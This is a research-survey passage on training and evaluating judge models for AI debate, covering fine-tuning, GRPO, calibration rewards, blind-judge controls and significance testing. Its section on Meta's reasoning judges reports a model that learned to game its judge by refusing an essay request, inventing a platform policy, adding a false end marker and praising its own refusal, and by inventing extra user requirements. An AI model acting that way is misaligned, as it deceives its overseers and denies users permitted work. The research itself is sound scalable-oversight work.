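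After too many passes through a small dataset, the model memorises the labels. Its training loss approaches zero, and its loss on validation debates starts to rise as its probabilities move towards 0 and 1. Accuracy can stay level throughout, because an overconfident judge may still pick the same side, so overfitting shows up earlier in validation loss. Arnesen and colleagues trained their first judge for two passes through its data, and Wang and colleagues did the same with theirs.

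### Reading the verdict from token probabilities

After training, the probability that the judge gives to answer A is

p(A | x) = π(A | x) / [π(A | x) + π(B | x)].

If the labels start with the same text, as Debater_A and Debater_B do, the researcher reads the probabilities at the first token where the labels differ.

The formula returns a number even when the judge would have started its reply with some other word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined this problem in small untuned judges comparing pairs of answers. Three Qwen3 models would not have begun with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs in one benchmark. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time when the researchers read it from the first token, but only 47.5% when they let the judge write a full reply. Nearly all the first-token reversals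 happened because the judge chose whichever answer was shown first.

The problem barely showed in accuracy, which differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods in seven of ten conditions. Fine-tuning on the verdict token should make such cases rare, because the first part of the loss penalises them. A researcher can check this by confirming that π(A | x) and π(B | x) add up to nearly 1.

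Judging each debate in both orders and averaging the two probabilities can reduce any remaining effect of speaking order. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A's debater speaks first and 0.6 when B's debater does. The average is 0.7, so the verdict is A with 70% confidence. The table compares the score of this average with the mean score of the two separate readings. Squared error is the squared difference between the probability given to A and the truth, which is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is.

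| Correct answer | Squared error, average | Squared error, separate readings | Log loss, average | Log loss, separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.26 |

Averaging lowers the squared error by the square of half the gap between the readings, whichever answer is correct. The reduction is only 0.01 here, but it would be 0.09 for readings of 0.9 and 0.3.

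A researcher who averages a judge's probabilities over both answer orders must use the probability of the same answer each time. If the answers swap labels and the researcher averages the probability of the letter A instead, a judge that consistently gives one answer 0.8 will score (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, as if both answers were equally probable.

Averaging over both answer orders helps most when an overconfident judge reverses its decision after the answers are swapped. Khan and colleagues reported that untuned GPT-4-Turbo did this in 25% of cases while remaining over 98% confident. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for the same answer average to 0.5, which reflects the judge's uncertainty much better. Random ordering stops the bias from favouring one side across the whole test set, but each verdict still depends on the order of the answers.

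An average can also hide disagreement between the two orders. Readings of 0.8 and 0.3 average to 0.55, which counts as a correct verdict if A is right. Singh and colleagues used a stricter measure that requires the right verdict in both orders. This case would be an error under their measure, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with those based on averages.

Asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict does not reliably solve the problem. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that compared two texts without reasoning first had fewer extreme differences between the two presentation orders, even in cases where their average difference was larger.

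### The data behind the GPT-4-Turbo judge

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a single judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, taken from the collections of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues. Using one judge for both formats meant that differences between judges could not explain a difference between debate and consultancy. The labels were the human judges' verdicts and confidences. The team had earlier tried gold labels as well, which produced a less well calibrated judge.

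The team estimated that about 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but the true share may be higher. In the final test, Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. At those rates, about 17% of the labels in the team's mixture of debates and consultancies would be wrong. However, the team's transcripts may have been easier to judge than those in the test.

Some labels were also verdicts given later in the exchange than the text they were paired with. To cover more questions without letting GPT-4's speeches dominate the data, the team used only the first speech from each of Khan and colleagues' consultancies. The human judges had given verdicts only after the third speech, so the team used those verdicts as labels for the first speeches.

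Arnesen and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate and that Khan and colleagues had found three rounds no more accurate than one. The second point holds for debates, but the substituted labels came from consultancies. In those, Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as the consultancy went on, mainly because incorrect consultants became less persuasive. Some of the labels therefore probably reflected information that the tuned judge did not have.

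The damage to the judge's choice of winner may have been small. After reading one speech, the judge would learn to estimate how often people end up accepting such a consultant, which is reasonable. The written percentage is more of a problem, because the judge would learn to state the confidence of someone who had read three speeches.

That may be one reason the percentages were less well calibrated than the probabilities of the debaters' names, which the researchers eventually used instead. They had not expected this, since they had trained the judge to express its confidence in writing. They suggested that learning to write uncertain percentages had also made the judge less certain about the name. A simpler explanation is that the log loss already rewards dividing the probability between the two names when similar transcripts have different winners.

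### How much the judge improved

On validation data, the tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than untuned GPT-4-Turbo for both debate and consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues show this only in a graph, but they give figures for the first version of the judge, which they trained in much the same way for debates with one speech per side. On debates between copies of several open models, tuning raised that version's accuracy from 69% to 74% and lowered its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.29 to 0.17. The untuned judge's score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

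Most of that improvement came from better-calibrated confidence. A judge that is right 69% of the time and always certain has a Brier score of 0.31, close to the untuned model's 0.29. If it gave 69% confidence every time, its score would be 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. Raising both accuracy and confidence to 74% would lower the score only to 0.19. The tuned judge did slightly better than that, which suggests it was more confident about the debates it got right than about those it got wrong.

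Tuning also removed two weaknesses the team had found by adding text to the speeches of the debater with the wrong answer. The untuned judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the added text restated the question together with that answer, and by the same amount when it was a closing line that imitated the judge's verdict.

The first tuned judge no longer favoured the consultant either. But the final judge accepted the answers of a new consultant, built on Llama 3 8B, only 36% of the time. The team suspected that this consultant was less skilled than the humans and GPT-4 models in the training transcripts, or just different from them. The right overall level of trust on validation data did not guarantee the right level with a new consultant. The team then used the judge, with its weights fixed, to train debaters.

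### A supervised judge from 2026

Several recent debate experiments, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use untuned judges. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, using open models of the size that Arnesen and colleagues had found too weak two years earlier. Their main judge, based on Qwen3-VL 8B, was trained on debates written by a stronger model, the cross-fitted debates, and some videos without debates. Unlike a judge in a QuALITY debate, it could also see the evidence directly, through twelve frames from each video and the accompanying text.

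The table shows that judge's performance on 1,324 test videos and its false positive rate on 543 harmless videos with scam-like features.

| Judge | Accuracy | Harmless videos called scams |
|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 82.3% | 34.8% |
| Tuned on labelled videos without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Tuned with debates, tested without them | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Tuned with debates, tested with them | 93.4% | 4.4% |

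Of the 11.1-point gain in accuracy, 10.4 points came from training on labelled videos alone. Debates added only 0.7 points, or about nine videos, although they reduced false alarms on the harmless videos from about 41 to 24. If the untuned judge had been compared only with the final one, debate would have seemed responsible for a gain that came mostly from ordinary training on labels.

Training on debates made more difference when Wang and colleagues showed the judge a single misleading argument. The argument overturned 8.5% of the model's correct verdicts before tuning, 12.9% after tuning on labels alone, and 2.2% after tuning with debates. For a second model, GLM-4.1V, the figures were 57.6%, 12.2% and 4.4%. Both models were hardest to mislead after training on debates, but tuning on labels alone made the first model easier to mislead and GLM-4.1V much harder.

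## Training a judge by reinforcement learning

A judge tuned on the verdict token answers as soon as it has read the transcript, so it can't first check a quotation or compare two claims in writing. Language models often do better on hard questions when they reason before answering. Researchers need good examples of that reasoning to teach it by supervised learning, and copying human judges' reasoning made Khan and colleagues' judge less accurate. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and researchers need only the label. They reward the judge when its final verdict is right and never grade the reasoning.

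### One update, step by step

Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers the same model gives to the same question. Suppose a judge reads a transcript whose gold label is A and writes eight judgments. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the reasoning differs each time. Five judgments end in A and earn a reward of 1, and three end in B and earn 0. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625.

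The advantage of a judgment is its reward minus the mean:

- for a correct judgment, 1 − 0.625 = 0.375
- for a wrong judgment, 0 − 0.625 = −0.625

The update makes the five correct judgments more probable and the three wrong ones less probable. If x is the transcript, yᵢ a judgment including its reasoning, and aᵢ its advantage, the weights move in the direction

Σ aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that raises the probability of that judgment fastest. Every word in a judgment gets the same advantage, so a bad argument gains probability whenever the verdict after it happens to be right.

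GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.484, which turns them into 0.77 and −1.29. This gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one of the eight judgments had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65. This extra weight helps the judge learn from hard transcripts, but if the label is wrong, it pushes the judge strongly towards a mistake it rarely made.

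If all eight judgments of a transcript are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from it. A judge with a 90% chance of being right on a transcript will get all eight right 43% of the time. At 50%, all eight judgments agree less than 1% of the time, so most of the learning comes from debates that are difficult for the judge.

Careless reasoning often earns a reward when there are only two answers to choose from. Suppose the judge checks the quotations in half of its judgments and is right in 80% of those. In the other half, it follows the more confident debater and is right in 60%. The mean reward is 0.7, so checking quotations has an average advantage of 0.1 and following the more confident debater has an average advantage of −0.1. Over many transcripts, the judge will learn to check quotations more often. But if the more confident debater were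 also right 80% of the time in the training debates, the reward would not favour either habit.

### Results on pairs of ordinary answers

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train judges that choose the better of two answers to a user's request. They made 22,000 training pairs without human labels. For mathematics problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result. For ordinary requests, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the request.

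The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and tried giving it a reward of 1 only when it chose correctly both times. A judge that always picks the first answer never earns this reward, but it would earn one half the time if each correct choice were rewarded separately.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, a judge must also pick the right answer in both orders. Training raised the score of a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B from 48.6% to 60.0%. Another version of the same model, trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 46.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 68.9%. The imitating model had learned from examples of general reasoning, not judging, so a judge might still gain from good examples of judging. In the 2026 version of *J1*, a 32-billion-parameter judge beat DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

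The trained judges learned to list criteria, write their own answer to the question and compare the two candidate answers with it. A debate judge could do the same for a mathematics problem, but not for a question about a story it has never seen.

### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

A reward of 1 or 0 also makes a judge overconfident. Suppose that answer A is correct in 70% of the transcripts that look alike to the judge, and that the judge chooses A with probability π. Its expected reward is

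0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π,

which is largest when π is 1. Supervised training with the log loss would have taught the judge to give A a probability of 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts overconfidence from this reward, because it measures accuracy alone.

Researchers can instead ask the judge to state its confidence and include that in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the reward for a correct answer with the Brier score. If z is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

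R = z − (c − z)².

| Verdict and stated confidence | Reward for correctness alone | Reward with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 95% | 1 | 0.9975 |
| Correct, 60% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, 60% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, 95% | 0 | −0.9025 |

If the chosen answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero only when the judge states its true chance of being right. The first term is larger for the more probable answer, so the judge does best by choosing that answer.

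The reward for correctness matters when a model can give any answer. With the Brier score alone, it could give an absurd answer with zero confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani and colleagues proved that combining the correctness reward with the Brier score prevents this, but combining it with the log loss does not. With the log loss, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it zero confidence, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of −0.19. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues did not show models exploiting such rewards on practical datasets. In a debate between two answers, this loophole hardly exists, since having zero confidence in B means being certain of A. A debate judge could therefore learn from just the Brier score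 of the probability it gives to answer A.

Damani and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often could not be sure of the answer. With the reward for correctness alone, the model was 63.0% accurate and its Brier score was 0.37, about what it would get by claiming certainty every time. With the combined reward, it was 62.1% accurate and its Brier score was 0.21. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points with the combined reward and 37 with correctness alone. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the combined reward, 46 with correctness alone and 40 before any training.

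Arnesen and colleagues read their supervised judge's confidence from its token probabilities. This method works badly when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model reaches the answer token. That token's probability is then close to 1, even when the reasoning could have gone the other way. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the method left a gap of 36 points. Asking the model to state its confidence avoids the problem, as does sampling several judgments and counting how many favour each answer.

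Reinforcement learning adds little for a judge that gives a verdict without reasoning. Suppose the judge samples a verdict from its own probabilities and receives a reward of z minus the probability it gave that verdict, where z is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that the average update then follows half the gradient of the Brier score. Anyone who has the label can calculate that gradient directly, without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the judge writes reasoning and nobody has a correct version to train it on.

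### Judging a solution and convincing a judge

In Google DeepMind's August 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues mainly report that training with debate reduces reward hacking, but they also used gold labels in two smaller experiments. They had noticed that the critic's reward stopped rising early in debate training and wanted to know whether the critic could do better. In both, a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and the researchers trained only the critic that read its solutions.

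In the B-judge experiment, the critic decided whether the solution was correct and earned a reward if its decision was right. In B-convince, the critic wrote to a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and earned a reward if that judge reached the right verdict. The critic therefore had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones, whereas in an ordinary debate it gains only by arguing against the solution.

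The critic in B-judge learned to classify solutions accurately, including on validation problems. The critic's reward also rose in B-convince, but slowly. Kenton and colleagues caution that the two rewards are not directly comparable because the tasks differ.

Progress in B-convince seems to have been slow because it was hard to get a weaker judge to act on what the critic could work out. An inability to recognise wrong answers was probably not the cause, since the labels and the kind of solutions were the same in both experiments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clear learning signal, or may have stuck too closely to its first assessment.

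Either fault would slow learning considerably. Suppose the judge follows the critic in one case out of five and otherwise keeps its own verdict. If the critic's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its reward rises by 30 percentage points in B-judge but by only 6 in B-convince. Detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many samples.

Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, because critics easily swayed the same judge in preliminary debates without a word limit, where they soon won almost every time by writing at length. The critic may also have lacked a good explanation. It could classify a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers, without finding the faulty step, and a judge unable to solve the problem would have only the critic's unsupported claim to rely on. The researchers did not analyse what the critics wrote in these experiments, so the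 cause is still unknown.

These results suggest that training the judge is worthwhile, since a frozen judge may fail to use much of the information a good critic has, but neither experiment tested this. The model in B-judge read a solution without any debate, and it was the stronger model rather than the weaker one meant to supervise it. It also needed gold labels, which are unavailable for the questions debate is meant for.

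### What models learned from Meta's reasoning judges

A judge that does well on a fixed test may still fail once another model trains against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using judges that scored ordinary responses, not debates. They used scores from 0 to 9 by gpt-oss-120b, a large open model they called the gold-standard judge, in place of human labels. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores.

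The non-reasoning judges learned by supervised training to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, using a reward that fell with the square of the error in their score. GRPO mainly fixed their formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% after imitation alone to under 1%. Some of these outputs, for example, repeated themselves without stopping.

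The researchers then trained three other small models to write responses that these judges would score highly, and had the gold-standard judge score the responses. Agreement in the table equals 100 when two judges always give the same score.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores of the models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
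| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Became very high |

The models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, while the gold-standard judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. The reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning without imitation failed in a similar way. One of them agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test as often as the successful 4B judge did, so agreement on that test did not predict which judges would fail when used to train a model.

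The high scores in the last two rows came from a trick, not from good responses. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and all of them used it. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the model refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, added a false marker for the end of the response and then praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to catch the trick, but the judge still gave it high scores. So did GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had played no part in the training. On a popular creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the 8B model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%.

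Training a model against the reasoning judges therefore taught it to deceive both them and stronger judges. The reasoning judges may have picked up some of the gold-standard judge's weaknesses by imitating it, but that would not explain why the model also deceived GPT-4.1.

In a smaller experiment closer to debate, the judge compared two responses side by side. The model trained on this judge learned to invent extra user requirements that its own response met and the other did not. But the experiment allowed no rebuttals. A debate opponent could point out that the platform policy or the extra requirement was made up, and the judge might then catch the trick, but the opponent would also be learning what the judge rewards. With or without an opponent, a stronger model's approval is poor evidence that training has worked, so researchers who train on debates need gold labels or careful human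 reading to check it.

### Reinforcement learning on debates themselves

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a judge by reinforcement learning on its own sampled verdicts in debates between models assigned opposing answers, though several come close.

*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with eight samples at a time, but its debates were cooperative. Two models with no side to defend answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. After each round, a moderator decided whether to continue or to stop and give a final answer. It received separate rewards for correct formatting, for stopping once a debater had proposed the right answer, and for giving the right answer itself.

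Training raised a Llama 3.1 8B moderator's accuracy on all five sets of questions, for example from 61.6% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. According to the published counts, a debater had already proposed every correct answer that the trained moderator gave, so the moderator was selecting from the debaters' answers. Much of the gain seems to depend on when the moderator ended the debate. When Hu and colleagues fixed the debates at three rounds and used the moderator only for the final answer, the trained version beat the untrained one on three sets of questions but did worse on the other two.

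*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigned one model to argue that a factual claim was true and another to argue that it was false. A Llama 3.1 8B judge then chose among four verdicts, including "not enough evidence". The paper calls the second stage of the judge's training reinforcement learning, but it used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. For each debate that the untrained judge had got wrong, another model saw the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it. DPO then made that response more probable and the judge's original response less probable, so this judge did learn from examples of reasoning.

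| Judge | Accuracy with fact-checkers' evidence | With retrieved evidence | With no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no tuning | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Debate, supervised tuning | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Debate, supervised tuning and DPO | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| No debate, supervised tuning | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |

The fully trained debate judge was the most accurate, but He and colleagues did not give the judge without debates a DPO stage, which may explain its lower accuracy. With supervised tuning alone, the debate judge was more accurate than the judge without debates on the fact-checkers' evidence and less accurate on retrieved evidence. DPO helped most when there was no evidence, raising accuracy by 18 points. The judge may have learned which kinds of claim tend to be false or which verdicts are most common, neither of which requires weighing arguments.

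Two other studies trained models on discussions among several models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applied preference training at the points where the models' reasoning diverged, and balanced the data so that the judge would not simply learn to side with the majority. *JudgePanel* (2026) trained a single model to write out a panel's discussion before giving a verdict, using about 8,700 simulated discussions that had ended in the correct verdict.

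Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a model on the Brier score in a more elaborate kind of debate. A "prover" broke a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gave each one a probability of being true. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning and the estimator, whose role is closer to a judge's, by supervised learning. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. Most of the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. The smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, and the labels were noisy answers from other language models, so even a well-chosen reward could do little to improve the results.

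## Checking that the trained judge uses the debate

A judge can become more accurate after training without getting better at weighing arguments. It can answer correctly without using the transcript if it has learned more about the subject, learned what correct answers tend to look like, or memorized the test questions during its original training.

A model can often pick out the correct answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions with ten options each, it chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 23% without fine-tuning and 10% for guessing. On a version of the TruthfulQA test with only two options, the fine-tuned model chose correctly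 83% of the time.

MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4-Turbo to an older test, MMLU. The same method scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Chandak and colleagues suggest that options written by language models make such shortcuts easier. A judge tuned on debates about MMLU-Pro could therefore learn to spot the machine-written answer.

Models do not always use these shortcuts. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 language models on 820 questions chosen to expose shortcut use, and found no sign of it when the models could see both the question and the options. But fine-tuning reinforces reliance on any cue that lowers the loss, so a tuned judge may rely on the wording of the answers even if the original model did not.

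It is harder to rule out that the judge remembers the test questions. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a test in which all the options are blank or identical and the model must still name the correct letter, which it can do only if it remembers the question. The test fails if the model learned the questions with the options in a different order. It would also miss a debate judge that remembers the correct answer but not its letter.

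### A blind judge with the same training

To control for all three, researchers tune a second judge from the same model, on the same questions and labels, but without the transcripts. This blind judge can still learn any patterns in the questions and answers. If the judge that reads debates is still more accurate on new questions, the difference probably comes from the transcripts. An untuned blind judge, like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiments, is not enough, because it hasn't learned from the training questions.

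Four measurements separate the gain from training and the gain from reading. Suppose they come out as follows.

| Judge | Without transcripts | With transcripts | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Tuned | 69% | 75% | 6 points |

Tuning raised accuracy on debates by 9 points, from 66% to 75%. But the blind judge gained 7 points from the same questions without reading a single debate. The gain from reading rose only from 4 points to 6, so better use of the transcripts accounts for 2 of the 9 points. If U is the accuracy of the untuned judge and T that of the tuned one, the calculation is

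T(debate) − U(debate) = [T(blind) − U(blind)] + {[T(debate) − T(blind)] − [U(debate) − U(blind)]},

or 9 = 7 + 2. This assumes that the debate judge learned as much from the questions as the blind judge did. It may have learned less, because the transcripts offered an easier way to find the answer.

Carro and colleagues used a simpler control, asking the same judge for its answer before and after the debate. This works for people and untuned models. But a judge tuned only on transcripts has never had to answer without one, so it may do badly before the debate for that reason alone, which would make the debate look more useful than it was.

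Reading the debate can also make a judge less accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), human judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments and had no strong incentive to abstain.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini as judges of GPT-4o

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, 2024) compared tuned debate judges with tuned blind judges, a control taken from *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters had no information that the judge lacked, so their only advantage was being stronger models. Earlier studies with untuned judges had found little benefit from debate in that situation.

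The questions came from MMLU-Pro. For each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned about the nine wrong options and picked the most plausible to set against the correct answer. Two copies of GPT-4o, each told to defend one of the two answers, then debated over three turns. They wrote their opening statements independently and reasoned privately before each later reply. In a stronger version (best-of-4), another GPT-4o model chose each speech from four candidates.

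The researchers tuned the debate judges on 500 complete transcripts labelled with the correct answers, and the blind judges on the same 500 questions. They tested both on 1,000 questions. They ran each test debate in both speaking orders and averaged the results. They also tested judges on debates between copies of the judge's own original model. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

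| Judge | Blind | Debates by the judge's own model | Debates by GPT-4o | Debates by GPT-4o, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | – | – |

GPT-4o's ordinary debates raised the GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy by about 4 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 6. With best-of-4 debates, the gains were 6 and almost 7 points. With those debates, GPT-4o mini did as well as a blind GPT-4o judge, and GPT-3.5 closed a little over half the gap to that judge. The comparison probably understates what the debaters could contribute, because they reasoned in writing before replying, while the blind judge was trained only to give an answer.

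Results were weaker when judge and debaters were equally capable. GPT-3.5 gained only half a point, and the researchers report that GPT-4o's 3-point gain was not significant. GPT-4o mini still gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of itself. It may have benefited from the debaters' written reasoning rather than from knowledge it lacked. A blind judge that reasons before answering would control for this better.

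An untuned GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whichever model was debating, although it ranked the debaters' strength in a similar order. George and colleagues concluded that the judge needs fine-tuning. However, the blind judge in this comparison appears to be the tuned one, which had trained on 500 questions, so the untuned judge may have benefited from the debates and still scored lower.

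The tuned judges evidently used something in the transcripts, but it may not have been the arguments. George and colleagues point out that models such as GPT-4o are trained to be helpful and harmless, which may make them less convincing when they defend an answer they take to be false. A judge could learn to notice a half-hearted defence. The blind-judge control can't rule this out, because the cue is in the transcript. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show whether the judge needed two opposing debaters or would have gained as much from a single GPT-4o speech. George and colleagues got no gain from training on debaters of mixed skill, and a commenter suspected that distribution shift explained part of their results.

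### How large a difference 1,000 questions can detect

If a judge has accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 questions, this is 1.45 percentage points. Had the debate judge and the blind judge answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or 2.05 points. A difference would have to exceed 1.96 × 2.05, about 4.0 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

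Both judges answered the same n questions, so researchers can compare them question by question. If only the debate judge is right on b questions and only the blind judge is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. Pairing the answers removes the noise from questions that both judges get right or both get wrong.

George and colleagues' tables don't include the counts b and c, but we can estimate the standard error without them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many benchmarks the standard error of such a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's accuracy. That again gives 1.45 points, which corresponds to the two judges disagreeing on about 210 of the 1,000 questions.

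| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2.05 points | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Same questions, paired | 1.45 points | 2.8 points | 4.1 points |

The gains of about 6 points are significant under either test. GPT-3.5's gain of 3.95 points from ordinary GPT-4o debates is at the limit of significance under the unpaired test but is significant under the paired one. For the GPT-4o judge, whose accuracy is nearer 80%, the limits are about 3.4 points for the unpaired test and 2.5 for the paired test. Its gain of 3.05 points falls between them, so it might have been significant under a paired test. George and colleagues do not say which test they used.

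Smaller differences in their results could be due to chance. Best-of-4 added 2 points for GPT-3.5 and half a point for GPT-4o mini, which isn't enough to establish that it helped. The 1.6-point difference between training GPT-4o mini on GPT-4o's debates and training it on its own is also too small to show that it learned more from GPT-4o's. Researchers would need about 8,000 questions for a 1-point difference to be significant in a paired test.

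These calculations treat the questions as independent, but questions about the same story are not. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. QuALITY also asks several questions about each story, so results on it need the same correction. The calculations also leave out random variation between training runs, which researchers could measure by tuning each judge several times with different random seeds.

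### Whether the critic knows more and the judge checks

A blind judge shows how much the transcripts help, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a diagnostic for why they help in some cases and not others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used untuned judges. A stronger model, the proposer, solved each problem. A copy of it, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree, and then the weaker judge ruled on the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

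They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 for "correct" verdicts is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that are right and the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The diagnostic has two parts:

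- Does the critic classify solutions better than the judge does when it sees only the problem and the solution?
- Does the judge check the critic's objection, or take it on trust?

The comparison in the first part is close to the blind-judge control, since the judge sees an answer but no speeches about it. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the critic was a better classifier than the judge. Of the other two critics, the gpt-oss one was slightly worse than its judge, and the one in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better. A more obvious measure, how much better the stronger model is at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict whether debate helped, because it was positive in all five pairs.

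For the second part, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written reasoning and recorded whether the judges had done their own checking, for example by tracing the code on an input. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking.

| Stronger model / judge | Gain of debate over consultancy (macro-F1) | Checked, solution only | Checked, with critic's opening | Checked, full debate |
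|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 points | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 points | 78% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 points | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 points | 67% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points | 61% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less after a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues estimate that the smallest gain their tests on these pairs could reliably detect was about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

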